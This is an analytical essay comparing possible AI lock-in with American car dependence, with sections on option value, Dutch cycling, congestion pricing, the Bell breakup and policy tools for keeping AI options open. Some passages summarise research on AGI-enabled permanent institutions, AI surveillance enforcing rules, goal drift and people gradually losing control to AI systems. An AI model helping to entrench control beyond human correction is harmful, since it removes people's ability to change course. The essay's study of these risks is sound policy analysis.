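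Software projects have a similar limit. In the conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. If agents made coding and debugging ten times faster and changed nothing else, a project would still take about 70 percent as long as before.

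### What turnover leaves in place

If every customer could change supplier overnight, they would no longer be locked in to a firm, but they could still be locked in to the technology and the rules made for it. Chevrolet overtook Ford in American car sales in the late 1920s, but this did not loosen the new street rules.

Anthropic's growth has likewise done little to spread compute more widely. As it grew, Anthropic promised to spend at least $231 billion at Google and Amazon, so those two companies gain even when customers prefer Anthropic's models to theirs. A race between developers can also lead them to commit to more infrastructure, because they order gas engines and sign long leases before they know how much computing they will need.

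Public institutions can stay the same through decades of technical progress. Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, at enormous cost. An AI agent could draft a new electricity tariff or a repeal bill in minutes, but a regulator would still have to approve the tariff, and the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate.

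### The case for rules that never wear out

Holden Karnofsky thinks AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. The idea is part of his argument that this century could be the most important in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed it among the weakest parts, partly because no in-depth technical report backed it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) provide a long one in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that it would be feasible for people with AGI to build an institution that pursued almost any set of goals for millions of years, but they don't claim that this is likely.

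They also use "lock-in" more broadly than economists do, to describe any feature of society once there is little doubt about how it will turn out in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, favours this definition because the most important cases may involve rulers who could change their society, perhaps easily, but never will.

#### Storing a goal without errors

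A written constitution records only what its drafters thought to include, and later judges have to work out the rest. An AI system could learn a constitution's purpose in detail, and officials could restart the original copy of that system whenever a new case came up. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

Keeping the file intact is comparatively easy. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of an error at a given point before the next check. With a majority vote among three copies, an error gets through about once in 3,400 times, and with five copies about once in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so a careful institution would keep its copies in different places.

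The harder problem is that an AI system has to keep learning to stay useful, and what it learns may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every source of such drift. They suggest returning to an unaltered copy for important decisions and using less-informed copies to check the others. An institution that still feared drift could ban new lines of thought or halt technological progress, but this would be safe only for a government with no rivals, since a government with rivals would fall behind them.

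No one yet knows how to make sure an AI system has the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect people to solve a simpler version of this problem, given enough time, because human-level AI would be enough for their purpose.

For now, fast AI progress makes it harder to preserve a rule by building it into a model. A government that did this today would soon have to choose between running an outdated model and trusting a new one to apply the rule the same way.

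#### Automated enforcement

Rules often fail because nobody can enforce them, as American cities found with their first crosswalks. AI systems could in principle watch everybody all the time. Finnveden and colleagues use an estimate that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, having one AI watch each person around the clock would cost about $88,000 per person a year, roughly US GDP per person. If the price fell a hundredfold, it would cost less than $900. Computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, and at those rates a hundredfold fall would take 8 to 26 years.

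Even without AGI, a city could already use cameras to fine many jaywalkers. People could then no longer soften a bad rule by ignoring it, so it would stay as strict as when the council passed it. But more people might demand its repeal if they all had to obey it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that forecasts tend to leave out reactions like this. He criticises two accounts of how people might gradually lose control to AI systems. Both include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and in both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. His argument also applies to automated enforcement, at least until someone has built it, and the local votes against data centres show how early opposition can start. Once such a system exists, the argument would be weaker, because people under constant surveillance would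 find it hard to organise.

#### Ruling without human cooperation

Governments have always needed people to carry out their orders. Soldiers may refuse to fire, and some coups succeed because the army lets them. If AI systems did all the work that keeps a government in power, nobody's refusal would matter. A ruler's death wouldn't matter either if a copy could take over. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI in the 1950s to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. But mortality may limit dictators less than this example suggests. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people didn't age.

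Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance could keep it. The main weakness of their argument is that it doesn't show how anyone would gain such dominance. At present, the leading developers overtake one another within weeks. MacAskill, however, expects that AI capable of rapidly improving itself would turn a small lead into a decisive one.

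He also thinks lock-in could happen even if no single power dominates the world. One country could lock in its own institutions, or two could sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it. Depending on how those systems are designed, the two governments might be unable to cancel the treaty even if both wanted to, which would make it harder to undo than any zoning code or trust fund.

Long-lasting rules aren't necessarily bad. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes. Founders could therefore use the same methods to protect elections or to abolish them.

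### How ten years could become ten thousand

MacAskill doesn't think rulers would need all these powers at the start. A government that was secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the 40 after that. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether the government can last indefinitely depends on how its risk of falling changes from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10 percent per stage, the government has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten stages, which add up to more than 10,000 years, but it is certain to fall eventually. If the risk halves at each stage, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

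History offers little evidence that a dominant firm's risk of being displaced keeps shrinking. The streetcar companies got cities to regulate most of the jitneys off the road, but still lost their passengers to private cars. MacAskill replies that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always settles. This analogy shows only that past upheaval doesn't guarantee more of it. The ball settles because friction slows it down, so MacAskill has to identify something that would slow upheaval in the same way. His main candidates are a world power with no rivals and a time when nobody has anything major left to invent. If either arrived, the streetcar companies would be a poor guide, because a new technology defeated them.

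### Slow adoption as a safeguard

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet and predicts that its main effects will take decades. Companies have to turn better models into products, people have to learn to use those products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric generators. Narayanan said in a talk that they took 40 years to work out how to reorganise factories around power they could send anywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that harm comes when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so governments and employers would have many chances to correct course.

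The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, double the share two years earlier, and that AI spread as far in two years as the internet did in about five. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to AI isn't the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. Gallup's figures for the third quarter of 2026 support both sides in part, since 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16 percent used it daily.

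Critics doubt that the barriers will hold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the argument that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can keep gaining abilities until it can do everything people can. If it can, it could also do much of the reorganising that took factories 40 years.

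Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems come to build their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan said in 2026 that even then, many limits would lie outside the laboratory. Medical treatments, for instance, often need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years.

Law and medicine will probably slow AI down, but slow adoption is weak protection against lock-in. The car was a normal technology in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and they use it as an example of one with unpredictable effects on society. Americans had 31 years to change course between the Los Angeles ordinance and the interstate act, but car dependence deepened.

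When adoption is slow, companies and governments also make long commitments before anyone knows how organisations will use AI. A gas plant that opens in 2029 could run for 30 years or more, whether hospitals take five years or twenty-five to reorganise around AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) partly accept this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call existing institutions an important source of stability but say those institutions need serious reform.

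### What would count as evidence

These views make different predictions, and some of them are testable within a few years.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Companies with years of work stored on one AI service switch as readily as new customers choose | Fast progress loosens lock-in to firms |
| New developers reach the top without renting from a hyperscaler | Fast progress also loosens the hold of those who own compute |
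| One developer's lead grows from weeks to years as its models take over its research | MacAskill is right that small leads can become decisive |
| Governments give AI systems police or military powers that no official can override | Rulers could come to need less human cooperation |
| Hospitals and offices reorganise within a year or two of a leap in AI's abilities | Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about the speed of adoption |
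| Legislatures and regulators repair bad AI rules before much depends on them | Slow adoption does leave time to correct course |

Kapoor and colleagues plan to test directly whether AI agents can do research, by regularly giving them long, open-ended problems. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Even if reviewers accept papers from later agents, that alone won't show that one company can stay ahead, because its rivals may have equally good agents.

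## How options are kept open, and what it costs

Governments have to approve power plants, sign contracts and pass laws before anyone knows whether AI customers will leave a supplier they have used for years, or whether one developer will gain a permanent lead. Economists can estimate the value of delaying such a decision, or of making it in a way that a later government can reverse.

### What waiting is worth

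In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wilderness that nobody could restore after building on it. They argued that a government has an extra reason to preserve such land for now if it expects to learn more about the land's value. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed a similar idea for business investment. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) describes a firm that can't get its money back once it has invested, but can wait for news about prices and costs before it does. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas relate.

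Suppose a project costs 100 and will return either 180 or 60, with equal chances, and in a year everyone will know which. In the first two rows of the table, the owner can't recover any of the 100 by selling the project. In the third, the owner can sell it for 80 after bad news instead of collecting the 60.

| | Gain in the good case | Gain in the bad case | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 80 | −40 | 20 |
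| Wait a year, then build only in the good case | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Build now, with the right to sell for 80 | 80 | −20 | 30 |

Before counting the cost of delay, waiting a year is worth 20 more than building now. This difference is the option value, and waiting is the better choice if the delay costs less than that. The option value equals the chance of the bad case (50 percent) multiplied by the loss it would bring (40). If the chance were only 10 percent, the option value would be 4, and almost any delay would cost more than it saved. A right to sell adds half as much value as waiting, without the delay.

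The OECD, an economic research organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. A government that waits without learning anything only loses time. Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If a hospital delays buying a system that finds cancers earlier, some patients who could have been saved will die.

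The calculation also depends on who bears the loss. If a utility's other customers have to cover the loss of 40 in the bad case, the company that wants the power plant gains 40 on average whether it builds now or waits. Even a small cost of delay would then lead it to build now, although waiting would be better for the company and the other customers combined.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British writer David Collingridge described the main obstacle to following this advice. While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply but doesn't know what will go wrong. Once the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred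 roads.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that would be quick and cheap to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

The dilemma is less strict than it sounds, because people notice some harms early. Traffic deaths were already well known when Cincinnati voted on speed governors in 1923. The difficulty of changing course also varies widely between cases, and the places that have moved away from the car suggest why.

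### Dutch cities kept their cyclists

Dutch cities filled in canals and cleared houses for wide roads in the 1950s and 1960s, and cycling fell as people bought cars. In 1972, the worst year, traffic killed more than 3,200 people, many of them children. Parents and cyclists joined a campaign called Stop de Kindermoord ("Stop the Child Murder"), and the oil crisis of 1973 gave politicians another reason to listen.

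Some changes were quick to introduce. In September 1977 Groningen divided its centre into four sectors and stopped cars from driving directly between them. Drivers had to return to the ring road to get from one sector to another, while cyclists could ride straight through. The city had planned the scheme for years but put it in place overnight, mostly with signs and one-way streets.

Rebuilding took much longer. Utrecht had replaced part of its medieval moat with a motorway-style road that opened in 1973. In 2002 voters backed a plan to bring the water back, and in 2020 it flowed all the way round the old centre again, 47 years after the road opened.

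The Dutch could build on compact old centres, mostly short trips, and the many people who had never stopped cycling. When Delft completed a network of cycle routes in the 1980s, the share of trips made by bicycle rose only from about 40 percent to 43 percent. An American suburb that built the same network would start with almost no cycling.

The Dutch didn't give up cars. They kept building motorways between their cities and now have about one car for every two people. Traffic killed 675 people in 2024, about a fifth as many as in 1972. The Dutch case is evidence that a country can stop car dependence from deepening while it still has alternatives, but it offers little evidence about how to restore them once they are gone.

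### Motorways that were never finished

American protesters had most success against motorways that were still only planned. In 1959 San Francisco's supervisors rejected seven of the city's ten planned routes. Massachusetts halted most motorway building around Boston in 1970, but by then the state had cleared a long strip of homes and businesses for one route. The strip became a park and a new metro line, which opened in 1987, and the displaced residents did not get their homes back.

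Before 1973, a US city that turned down a motorway usually lost the federal contribution, which covered 90 percent of the cost. A change in federal funding that year made cancellation much easier by letting cities give up an unbuilt section of interstate and spend the federal money on public transport. Portland, Oregon, did this with the Mount Hood Freeway and put part of the money into a light rail line that opened in 1986.

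Cities have also removed finished motorways, but mostly minor ones. Milwaukee demolished its Park East Freeway in 2002–03 for about $25 million. It was a short spur because the city had cancelled the rest of the route decades earlier. Rochester, New York, filled in part of a sunken ring road between 2014 and 2017 for a similar sum. San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway was also a fragment of a longer planned route. In each case, ordinary streets remained to take the traffic, and the public owned the land.

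Removing a main route costs far more. New York State's project to replace an Interstate 81 viaduct in Syracuse has a budget of about $2.25 billion, partly because through traffic needs another route. So the cheap removals are a poor guide to the cost of undoing the whole interstate system.

### What developers built after parking minimums went

Parking minimums are easier to undo than roads because a council can repeal them at a single meeting. In 2017 Buffalo, New York, became the first large American city to abolish them citywide. Daniel Hess and Jeffrey Rehler studied 36 large projects from the next two years and found that just under half had fewer spaces than the old code required. Projects that mixed homes with shops or offices had 53 percent fewer. Most single-use projects still met or exceeded the old minimum, presumably because their developers expected customers to drive.

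Seattle reduced or removed its parking minimums near frequent public transport in 2012. C. J. Gabbe, Gregory Pierce and Gordon Clowers studied 868 residential developments from the following five years and found that they had 40 percent less parking than the old rules would have required, or about 18,000 fewer spaces. That saved an estimated $537 million in construction costs, roughly $9,000 for each of some 60,000 homes. The evidence that repeal leads developers to build more homes is weaker, because cities often change other zoning rules at the same time.

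Reform worked quickly here because each landowner could respond alone, but it affects only new buildings. If a city replaces 1 percent of its buildings a year and the new ones have 40 percent less parking, total parking will fall by about a tenth in 25 years. Buffalo and central Seattle also had streets where people could walk to a shop or a bus. On Livonia's industrial strip, repealing a parking minimum would probably change very little for a long time.

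### New York's congestion charge

Since 5 January 2025 most drivers have paid $9 at busy times to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street. According to *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the MTA, the state agency that runs the city's trains and buses, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11 percent. The charge raised more than $550 million after costs. By November 2026 the agency was reporting a 15 percent fall in traffic, according to Nessen's *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC* (2026).

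The agency has an interest in good news, so an outside estimate is useful. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data to compare speeds in the zone with what they would probably have been without the toll. Traffic moved 11 percent faster. Speeds also rose on roads leading to the zone, and because many more trips take place there, most of the total benefit to drivers went to people who never paid the toll. Cook and colleagues found little effect on shopping, visits or air quality, but the press release cites a Cornell University study in which fine-particle pollution in the zone fell by 22 percent. Because these findings on pollution conflict, the evidence on traffic is much firmer.

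New York could charge drivers because most of its commuters had another way to get to work. In 2006–10, 39 percent of commuters there went by rail, 12 percent by bus and 30 percent by car (Schuetz, Giuliano and Shin, 2018, *Can a Car-Centric City Become Transit Oriented?*). In Los Angeles County, 84 percent drove and 0.4 percent took the train, even though the area had spent about $9 billion on new railways by the 2010s.

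Schuetz and colleagues also studied 28 Los Angeles stations that opened between 1992 and 2003, and compared each with busy junctions nearby. They found no increase in jobs around the stations in the first five years, and an increase at only a few in the next five. Well-organised homeowners had kept the lines away from some of the densest job centres. The data end in 2009, so jobs near the stations may have increased since. But Los Angeles closed its last streetcar line in 1963, and half a century later it was still far from replacing the streetcar system.

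The legal fight over New York's congestion charge continued past the charge's first year. The state legislature approved the charge in 2019, and the governor postponed it in June 2024, weeks before it was due to begin. The Trump administration then tried to withdraw federal approval, but a judge ruled the attempt unlawful in the spring of 2026. That July an appeals court rejected two suburban counties' bid to halt the toll (Uebelacker, 2026, *Second Circuit rejects last-ditch bid to pause NYC congestion toll*). The federal dispute has continued on appeal (Law360, *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing*). In November, however, the administration offered other cities $100 million to manage congestion, including with tolls like New York's.

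Nessen reports that Janno Lieber, who heads the transport agency, said the long federal review had helped to protect the charge in court. The agency has borrowed billions of dollars against the revenue and is relying on the charge to fund $15 billion of projects. So the charge, like the highway fund before it, is becoming hard to undo.

### How regulators opened the telephone network

The American telephone system is a closer precedent for AI than streets are, because a single company controlled most of it. In 1956 AT&T, the parent of the Bell System, owned or controlled 85 percent of local telephone facilities and 98 percent of long-distance ones. Its local companies bought all their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. The government had sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but the Defense Department lobbied for Bell, and the case ended in a milder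 settlement. AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of other industries.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied the 7,820 patents that the settlement freed. Over the next five years, other companies' inventions that built on them, measured by patent citations, rose by 17 percent. The increase was 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors and about 6 percent among large, old companies. The transistor was among the technologies that spread faster.

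Yet Watzinger and colleagues found no such increase in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now use Bell's telephone patents, but the patents were of little use to rival manufacturers because Bell's local companies would not connect a customer's telephone unless Western Electric had made it.

Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, challenged that rule. His Carterfone held an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle and passed the conversation to a two-way radio. AT&T told its customers not to use the device. The company argued that it could not be responsible for the network without controlling everything attached to it, and that outside manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

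The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). "No one entity need provide all interconnection equipment for our telephone system," it wrote. AT&T could still ban harmful devices. It could also set technical standards and revise them as the network improved, and people whose devices no longer complied would have to rebuild them or stop using them.

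AT&T then required customers to connect outside equipment through its own protective device. Dozens of start-ups began selling modems anyway, but according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*, an online history, it took years before they could compete without obstruction. In 1973 state regulators looked at 1,523 faults and concluded that customers' own equipment was harming the service. Five weeks later, according to the same history, the FCC reviewed the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and AT&T's. Later in the decade the FCC replaced the protective device requirement with a registration system.

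The government separated Bell's local companies from the rest in 1984. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that patents in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent compared with similar fields, with a plausible range of 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patents fell by 24 percent, but the number of its most important patents did not fall. The local companies also began to buy more equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases dropped from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986.

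### Six ways to keep AI options open

Each measure below keeps a different choice open, and most had some counterpart when American cities were adapting to the car.

| Measure | Choice it preserves | Main cost | Nearest counterpart for cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit terms and data export | Replacing a supplier | Higher prices, and more ways for data to leak | No clear one |
| Several suppliers | Moving work at short notice | Duplicate skills, systems and security checks | Jitneys beside streetcars, which cities mostly refused |
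| Expiry dates | Ending a rule or subsidy without a repeal | Uncertainty and repeated lobbying | Trial periods for traffic codes |
| Public compute | Research and essential services without a commercial cloud | Duplication at a smaller scale | City-owned public transport, which some cities adopted |
| Separation of layers | Competing in one layer without owning the others | Lost scale and years in court | A 1935 law that split streetcars from power companies |
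| Minimum-payment power contracts | Leaving a power plant unbuilt | Delay, and a barrier to small developers | Compulsory insurance for drivers, which nearly every state refused |

#### Exit terms and several suppliers

Exit terms are usually the cheapest of the six, and the EU's Data Act and the White House budget office's purchasing rules already call for some of them. In the worked example, the right to sell for 80 was worth 10, so a buyer should be willing to pay up to 10 more for a contract that includes it. But a right to leave is worth little if the buyer has never tested it. An agency could move one real task to another supplier each year to find out what goes wrong.

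Avoiding lock-in altogether can cost too much. *The Path to a Sovereign Tech Stack* (Eaves, 2025) describes a government agency that let its staff use Amazon's cloud only for computing and storage, not for the ready-made services that would tie them to it. On each project, the staff then had to write those functions themselves at great expense or give in and use Amazon's far cheaper versions.

Eaves, who teaches digital government at University College London, suggests a narrower rule. Governments would buy cloud services only from companies whose storage works with Amazon's S3 format, which many rivals already support. Microsoft could keep its own format as long as it also supported S3. He compares this with American railways in 1886, when workers converted 14,000 miles of southern track to the standard gauge in little more than 36 hours. The railways converted together because none would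 have gained much by converting alone.

With several suppliers, an agency can also switch at short notice if one has to withdraw a model. But it needs extra security checks, and its staff need two sets of skills because Google's cloud requires different expertise from Amazon's. Relying on one system is also a security risk. Eaves notes that South Korea may have permanently lost 858 terabytes of government data because its national cloud had no adequate backup. A second supplier is probably worth the expense for work that can't stop, but not for drafting letters.

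Jitneys were a clear equivalent in the car era. For about two years, they gave streetcar passengers a second supplier on the same streets. The cities that regulated them out of business had some good reasons, such as safety and the steady service that streetcar companies had to provide, but they also lost a cheap way to find out where people would ride a bus.

#### Expiry dates

Congress has repeatedly renewed the highway programmes, which suggests that an expiry date is weak protection once a large coalition depends on the money. Expiry dates work better early on, especially when they coincide with a decision the recipient already has to make. Data centre owners replace their chips about every six years, so a six-year tax exemption would let a state reconsider before each new purchase, while a 20-year exemption would cover three rounds of chips. Investors would want a higher return in exchange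 for the shorter exemption, and a state that needed the jobs might decide that the extra cost was too high.

City councils in the 1920s could have adopted the model traffic ordinance for a trial period. Los Angeles had banned downtown parking in 1920 and quickly dropped the ban, so councils knew how to reverse a traffic rule. A trial would have let them compare deaths, speeds and streetcar delays before drivers and police got used to the new code.

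#### Public compute

A publicly owned data centre would let university researchers test AI models without asking a company for computing time. It could also keep an openly published model running for hospitals if a commercial supplier withdrew. Since 2024, a small US National Science Foundation pilot has given researchers access to computing, much of it donated by companies.

Owning the computers is much more expensive. At the prices Van Nieuwerburgh used, a 200-megawatt campus would cost $8.2 billion, and replacing its equipment every six years would add about $930 million a year.

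If four leading companies each had a single one-gigawatt campus, the public campus would be a twentieth the size of those four combined. It would be large enough to check companies' claims about their models, but probably too small to train a rival to the strongest ones. It would also still depend on chips from an outside supplier.

Public ownership did not save Detroit's streetcars. The city bought them in 1922 and closed the last line in 1956. Los Angeles turned down a regional rapid transit plan in the 1920s, the clearest case of a public alternative that was available and refused. The system would have been expensive, and Detroit's experience suggests that building it would not have guaranteed its survival.

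#### Separation of layers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, and they also invest in and compete with their own cloud customers. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) therefore proposes a federal law that would separate cloud companies from some of their other businesses, require them to treat customers neutrally, and make it easier to move data.

The telephone evidence partly supports this. Sharing Bell's patents did not increase competition in telephones while Bell controlled the connection to customers, but separation later increased it considerably. This is a reason to doubt remedies that make a dominant company share its data but leave it in control of its route to customers.

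The government needed ten years to break up Bell, from the lawsuit in 1974 to the separation in 1984, and no AI company has a market share close to Bell's 85 percent of local telephone service. Separating an AI company's businesses could also lose savings, such as those from designing chips, data centres and models to work together. A neutrality rule modelled on Carterfone would cost less and leave separation available for later. Cloud companies could refuse a connection only if they showed that it did harm.

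Separation went wrong with streetcars. A 1935 law meant to break up sprawling electricity companies led many of them to sell their streetcar lines, leaving the lines without an owner that could cover their losses. National City Lines later bought some of those lines.

#### Minimum-payment power contracts

Minimum payments can shift the loss to the company that wants a power plant. If the company has to cover the 40 in the bad case, building now is worth only 20 to it and waiting is worth 40, so it has the same reason to wait as everyone else. It also knows better than the utility whether it will need the power. Requests in Ohio fell by more than half after a minimum-payment rule took effect.

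The drawback is that Amazon can promise twelve years of payments far more easily than a start-up can. A regulator could reduce the minimum for small projects, which also do less damage if they fail. Even so, some useful data centres would open later, or in another state with easier terms.

Compulsory insurance would have done something similar for cars, by making drivers set money aside for the people they might injure. Massachusetts required it from 1927, and New York became the second state to do so in 1956, the year of the interstate act. Massachusetts still developed many car-dependent suburbs, so insurance alone was not enough to prevent them.
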